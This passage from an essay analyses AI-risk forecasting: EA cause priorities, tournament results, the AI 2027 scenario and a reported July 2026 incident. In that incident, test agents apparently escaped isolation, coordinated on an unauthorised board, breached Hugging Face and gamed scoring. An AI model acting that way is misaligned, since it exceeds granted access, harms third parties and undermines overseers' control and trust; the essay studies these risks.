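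One reply was that the change was more honest, because organisers had long counted a career change into AI as their main kind of success. The critics answered that organisers had wanted people to do the most good, and had been open to learning that for some people this meant working on animal welfare. They worried that an organisation that stops comparing causes won't notice if AI stops being the best one, or if its own AI work drifts towards whatever impresses governments. That danger is real, since even good reasons for choosing AI need rechecking as the field grows. Garfinkel's 2018 case for AI, for example, rested partly on the field having fewer than 100 people.

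Under Chappell's rule about portfolios, a specialised organisation can still fit into a diversified movement. Problems arise when many organisations specialise in the same cause for the same reasons, and each can assume that others are covering the rest.

The survey only partly supports the complaint that AI crowded out other causes. Between 2022 and 2024, animal welfare was the only cause other than AI whose rating rose. Climate change and mental health fell to their lowest recorded ratings. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, only 19% of respondents gave mental health a top or near-top rating. But both had been falling since 2020, when ratings of most causes peaked, and the movement lost a good deal of money when FTX collapsed. The survey also measured ratings rather than budgets, and a student who rates animal welfare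 highly may still find that the only active campus group is about AI.

### Slower, different or unaffected?

The evidence that caution slowed effective altruists down is strongest for Open Philanthropy, where it delayed grants for AI work and reserved money for other causes. For everyone else, the evidence is mostly the survey's correlation between attitudes and ratings, which can't show which came first. Ngo says he entered the field on arguments he had not examined, which suggests that the cautions failed to reach some of the people who needed them.

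It is easier to show that doubts about the argument changed people's work. Garfinkel turned to what AI might do to relations between states, Ngo and Carlsmith studied the argument's foundations, and Open Philanthropy paid forecasters to challenge its views. Levin's reason for valuing partial successes is also a reason to prefer modest laws to a single grand solution. Only some of this came from Karnofsky's distinction, and progress in machine learning would have pushed researchers towards experiments anyway.

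The strongest evidence that the cautions had little effect is the movement's overall shift towards AI. AI rose in the survey year after year, and a leading careers organisation bet its future on it, while most respondents continued to reject general deference to experts. This doesn't prove that the cautions failed, because people who followed them would also have moved towards AI as support for the argument became more robust. To distinguish those people from others who simply went along with the movement, somebody would have needed to ask both groups, before the evidence came in, what would change their minds.

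## What do forecasts and events up to 2026 say about the two styles?

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people worried and unworried about AI what would change their minds, before the evidence came in. This work began in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They also answered dozens of smaller questions whose answers would soon be known. The tournament closed at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

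Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. Nobody can pay forecasters today for being right about 2100, especially about extinction, so for the distant questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The table gives the median forecasts about AI, where extinction means a world population below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
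|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimated probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Yet Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups would give AI the largest share when dividing another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only by the end of the tournament, and only when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

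Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested this was partly because many participants hadn't met the arguments about AI before. He doubted that a couple of months, also spent on a dozen other questions, was long enough to absorb them. Participants had practical complaints too. One recalled waiting over a week for feedback from teammates, by which time they had forgotten the details and had only old notes.

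The experts were also an unusual sample. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who spend months debating existential risk may be readier than most to believe in it. So the gap is partly between people close to effective altruism and people further away, and we can't infer from it what AI experts in general think.

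The same discussion included a separate survey of the public, in which people who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A difference that large would turn an answer of 5% into one in 20 million. An employee of the institute expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters much less. That is plausible, but even a small part of the effect could account for much of the disagreement about AI.

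### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. It matched them with 11 concerned researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The sceptics read Karnofsky's series on the most important century. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. In regular calls, sceptics and concerned participants had to summarise each other's views.

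The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions caused little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

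Each side could state the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. One concerned participant summed up the sceptics' view as a point about reference classes: the case for AI risk relies on long lines of reasoning, vague concepts and no direct evidence, and arguments like that are often wrong. Alexander's point about Velikovsky was similar. Some on the concerned side argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, as Soares had told Carlsmith.

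The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists four expectations that drove the gap:

- how soon AI will far exceed people at everything that matters
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society will respond

The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

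Concerned participants were also more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help anyone forecast. This study comes closer than any other to comparing the two styles directly. It found that trust in long arguments goes with high estimates of AI risk, at least among people chosen because they disagreed, but it can't show which style is more accurate. The institute lists that as a question it would like to answer. A version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

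Over longer periods, the groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

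The project's most useful result is a record of what each side said would change its mind. Participants proposed about 250 events that might happen by 2030. For the best of these, they estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if it happened. In the table, METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
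|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |

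If METR made such a finding, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. But sceptics thought this so unlikely that, in expectation, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Both sides also relied on other people's judgment. The row about researchers shows that the concerned group would be far less worried if alignment researchers were, while the median sceptic would not change their estimate. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, so although they distrust long arguments, they still relied on judgment, mostly that of people like themselves.

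The estimates also varied with how long people had to think. When asked about the risk if the deadly events happened, the concerned group gave a median of 37% in a ten-minute version of the question and 17% when people had about an hour. Perhaps with more time they thought of how governments would react. Anyone who uses these estimates should expect further thought to change them by similar amounts.

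### Who was right about the near future?

By 2025 the tournament's organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it most. The first three rows of the table below cover standard tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The last row covers the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

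| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The rule for updating odds shows how much this should count. The experts gave the olympiad result 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7, times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives

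2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

so four independent results would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by 65 to one. They aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models probably lies behind all of them. If they amount to one surprise, the evidence is worth about three to one. That is still a good reason to prefer the experts on how fast AI improves, though they too were surprised.

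On other subjects, the forecasters overestimated progress. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had given a median forecast of 0.32 million tonnes, and experts 0.60 million. Across all scored questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average performer and someone in the top sixth. That fits Karnofsky's argument, and Tetlock's findings about foxes, that combining several views works better than relying on one. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", and even the combined forecasts didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Such rules do well when most things change slowly or stay on their current course. The two sides disagree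 partly about whether AI will keep doing so.

The institute found almost no correlation across the tournament between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the long-run risks. The results therefore don't show that people who were too sceptical about the olympiad are also too sceptical about extinction.

The superforecasters' other answers help to explain why. Hadshar and the institute report that after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. The estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Even assuming this pace of progress, the superforecasters put the risk lower than the experts had without that assumption. Their estimate therefore depends mainly on doubts about what would happen after AI became that capable.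 An AI can excel at mathematics without wanting to hurt anyone, and one that did want to would still have to overcome the resistance of eight billion people.

In 2023, both the sceptics and the concerned group expected that learning AI had solved new mathematical problems by 2030 would change their estimates of AI risk only slightly. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's would fall from about 24% to 20%.

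Mistakes in forecasting AI capability matter for anyone who is calm mainly because they think advanced AI is far away. Some of the sceptics argued this way, and one said their own view would be very different if the question covered the next three centuries instead of just this century. People who hold this view should become more worried when AI advances sooner than they expected.

In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people forecasting 2025 in particular had overestimated progress on benchmarks, though it advises against drawing large conclusions from that. A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who had registered predictions in December 2024, was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic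 about AI companies' revenue. After years of being too cautious about test scores, people may have overcorrected and overlooked revenue.

Epoch AI also warns against treating test scores as a proxy for everything else. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but people who expect the same scores can still disagree about what a system with those scores could do outside a test.

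### A long story with dates in it

The best-known recent piece of sequence thinking about AI is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It tells a single story in which companies automate their own research, AI becomes vastly more capable within about three years, and people either lose control of it or narrowly keep it. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, the reviewer who had put a 65% chance on the catastrophe Carlsmith described. Alexander, who had defended refusing to follow such arguments, helped write it.

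Kokotajlo had earned an audience with a story he published in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly all of it right. Among the errors it lists, he predicted two events too late (America's limits on chip exports to China, and an AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy) and expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive. This is an impressive record for one story, but other people wrote stories in 2021 too, and readers now remember his because it turned out mostly right.

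A story with many details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepted this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research. He said a vague account is more likely to be true, but a specific one lets people work out what would follow, even if that version is unlikely. Karnofsky makes the same case for exploring with sequence thinking. The scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so even he, as lead author, thought there was about an even chance that events would take longer.

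The team graded its own predictions for 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), it concluded that the measurable things had moved at roughly 65% of the pace in the story. If everything kept to that pace, the three years from January 2025 would take

3 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 4.6 years

and the events of December 2027 would happen around August 2029. The scenario itself expects progress to accelerate once AI does the research, so one slow year might delay the end by more or less than this. The single figure also hides differences. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the prediction, while the companies' valuations had pulled the combined score down.

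After one year, progress was a third slower than predicted. That would ruin an engineering schedule, but it is a mild error for a forecast that many readers had thought absurd. The first year's result also doesn't test the frightening part of the story, which comes later.

A critic who writes under the name titotal had meanwhile attacked the model behind the dates. In one version of it, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete takes 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first takes five months, an endless series of doublings takes

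5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5 × 10 = 50 months

after which AI can complete tasks of any length whatever. Nearly the same date comes out whether AI starts with tasks of a minute or an hour, since the early doublings make up so little of an infinite number. Titotal objected that this assumption was doing most of the work with little evidence behind it. A person could spend weeks improving the other inputs and hardly move the answer, just as the donor in the space example could add discounts for ever.

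Sceptics have made dated predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) called the scenario way off and predicted that, by the end of 2027, nothing particularly scary would happen and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. It was fair to publish this prediction, but "particularly scary" is vague, and some events in the summer of 2026 arguably already qualify.

In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028, a later date than they had given in 2025. To qualify, a single system must pass a fixed set of tests, including an old video game. The forecast can therefore slip even while AI makes impressive progress, because nobody has bothered to run all the tests on one system.

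### What the agents did in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, which it believed were isolated from one another and from the outside world. Some broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to learn how the test would score them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

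The agents in the Hugging Face incident were in a hacking test, so it isn't surprising that they hacked. But no one had invited them to attack a real company or to organise among themselves. That makes it harder to argue, as a sceptic could before, that AI systems seek power only when researchers design a scenario to provoke it. The next table compares the incident with Carlsmith's six premises.

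| Premise | What the incident supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable, planning systems are possible | Agents can plan and cooperate in a real attack | Whether they can beat the best people at science, strategy or persuasion |
| There are strong incentives to build them | A leading company was running them in large numbers | Very little |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | The agents did things their developer didn't want | Whether better training and monitoring would be enough |
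| Their power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | Agents took access that nobody had given them, as a means to something else | Whether the damage could grow that far |
| Nearly all humans permanently lose power | OpenAI took a week to connect the attack to its own agents | Whether people could stop a much more capable system |
| This is an existential catastrophe | Nothing | Everything |

The evidence thins out further down the table. A sequence thinker can put this into numbers. Treating Carlsmith's first two premises as certain and leaving the rest alone gives

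0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or about 10%, twice his original total. Raising the third premise from 40% to 60% as well would give about 15%. But the superforecasters who reviewed his report would still get only 0.5% after accepting the first three premises completely, because they mostly expected people to contain dangerous systems, and here people did contain them.

They did so late, however. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on July 20. A week is a short delay when the attack is a nuisance, but it would have been a long one if the agents had been able to copy themselves and hide. The incident therefore gives some support to both sides on the fifth premise, and which part seems more important depends on how capable you expect the next systems to be.

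Soares and Carlsmith had disagreed about warnings of this kind. The attack did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so it doesn't refute Soares's view that a system capable of that much damage would probably be able to kill nearly everyone. It does provide some evidence about how people react to warnings. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks, which is much less than the bans Carlsmith could imagine after a real disaster.

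In the 2023 answers, the event closest to this incident is a developer trying to disable a costly system after it seeks power, and the institute's list of behaviours that would count included hacking. Containing the agents may not amount to disabling the system. Even if it does, the median sceptic had said that such an event would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the median concerned participant had said it would raise theirs from 25% to 30%. People who now say that the incident proves the whole argument, or that it means nothing, are having a more extreme reaction than either group predicted for itself.

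Nobody has shown that the first row of that record has come true either. It requires AI that can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown in the outside world. Breaking into a company's systems is one of the skills needed, and the agents' secret board suggests another, but the sceptics had asked for the whole combination.

### The perspectives on the table

A cluster thinker would treat the incident as one perspective among several, rather than as an input to Carlsmith's chain. They would then consider what the other perspectives imply and how much each depends on the rest.

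| Perspective | Direction | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour of AI systems | More worry about unintended goals, some comfort about containment | Fairly high, though people who already worry design many of the tests |
| Surveys of AI experts | Moderate worry | Partial, since many have read the same arguments |
| Superforecasters | Low but not negligible risk | High from AI companies, lower from one another |
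| Developers' warnings | More worry, and soon | Low |
| Base rates | Comforting for technologies, alarming for species | High, but the choice of cases decides the answer |
| Past technology scares | Comforting | Overlaps with base rates |
| Economists' doubts | Slower change, with little to say about danger | Fairly high |

Surveys of experts have given fairly consistent estimates of the chance that AI will end humanity. The 5% median in Grace's survey of AI researchers is close to the 3% from the tournament's AI experts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism and the form of a question can change answers considerably. Still, it is unusual for the typical member of a field to give such a figure.

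Superforecasters' low risk estimates are the main evidence on the other side, though their good record is on short-range questions and they did worse than the experts at predicting AI's progress. Those who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave even lower risks, with a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. Their advantage may not reflect good judgment, because Hadshar and the institute found that it came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members talk to one another a lot.

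Not all good forecasters agree with them either. Lifland, who had put the probability of Carlsmith's catastrophe at 30%, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND, according to the announcement of "AI 2027". A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that a few forecasters with strong recent records, including Metaculus and the Samotsvety group, also give higher risks than the average superforecaster. The reader, who also gives higher estimates, warned that the sample was tiny and that confirmation bias might have made the pattern stand out.

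Forecasts from AI companies deserve less weight because the companies have a financial stake in the answer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts about a 6% chance on Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027, but credits the company for making a prediction at all. A warning that invites regulation may hurt the company that gives it, so it deserves more weight than a boast. The critics are also close to the people they criticise. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave comments on Redwood's essay, so a reader who found all four persuasive would have consulted one circle of colleagues.

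Base rates depend on which cases one counts. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, but that is limited reassurance, because nobody would be here to record it if one had. The concerned group in 2023 counted species instead, and large animals have done badly wherever humans arrived. Neither set of cases matches AI well. No earlier technology could make plans, and mammoths did not design humans and could not inspect them or switch them off.

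In 2023, one sceptic cited Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, as an example of a past scare. Very little went wrong, but programmers had spent years fixing the fault. Y2K can therefore support either the view that such fears are exaggerated or the view that people prevent disasters they take seriously. Before counting it as a false alarm, a cluster thinker should ask what would have happened if everyone had ignored the fault.

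Economists who doubt a sudden transformation point to the time it takes firms to reorganise around anything new. The sceptics of 2023 agreed. Their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 2%, compared with 43% in the concerned group. But when the institute asked what such growth would mean for the risk, ten participants said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four saw no difference. Some thought that AI useful enough to produce such a boom would have to be under control. So even if the economists are right, their argument helps to predict when a transformation might come but is very weak evidence about how dangerous AI would be.

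Overlap between these perspectives affects the result more than it might seem. Take the surveyed researchers' 5%, the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a figure of 0.1% that a reader might draw from past scares. The plain average is about 1.8%. Now add the tournament's experts at 3% and a worried developer at 10%, as though they were entirely separate sources:

(5 + 3 + 10 + 0.38 + 0.1) ÷ 5 ≈ 3.7%

The estimate has doubled, but if the two newcomers formed their views from the same essays as the researchers, nobody has learned anything new. A sceptic could bring it back down to about 2.7% by replacing the single figure for past scares with separate figures of 0.1% each for Y2K, overpopulation and the millennium cults.
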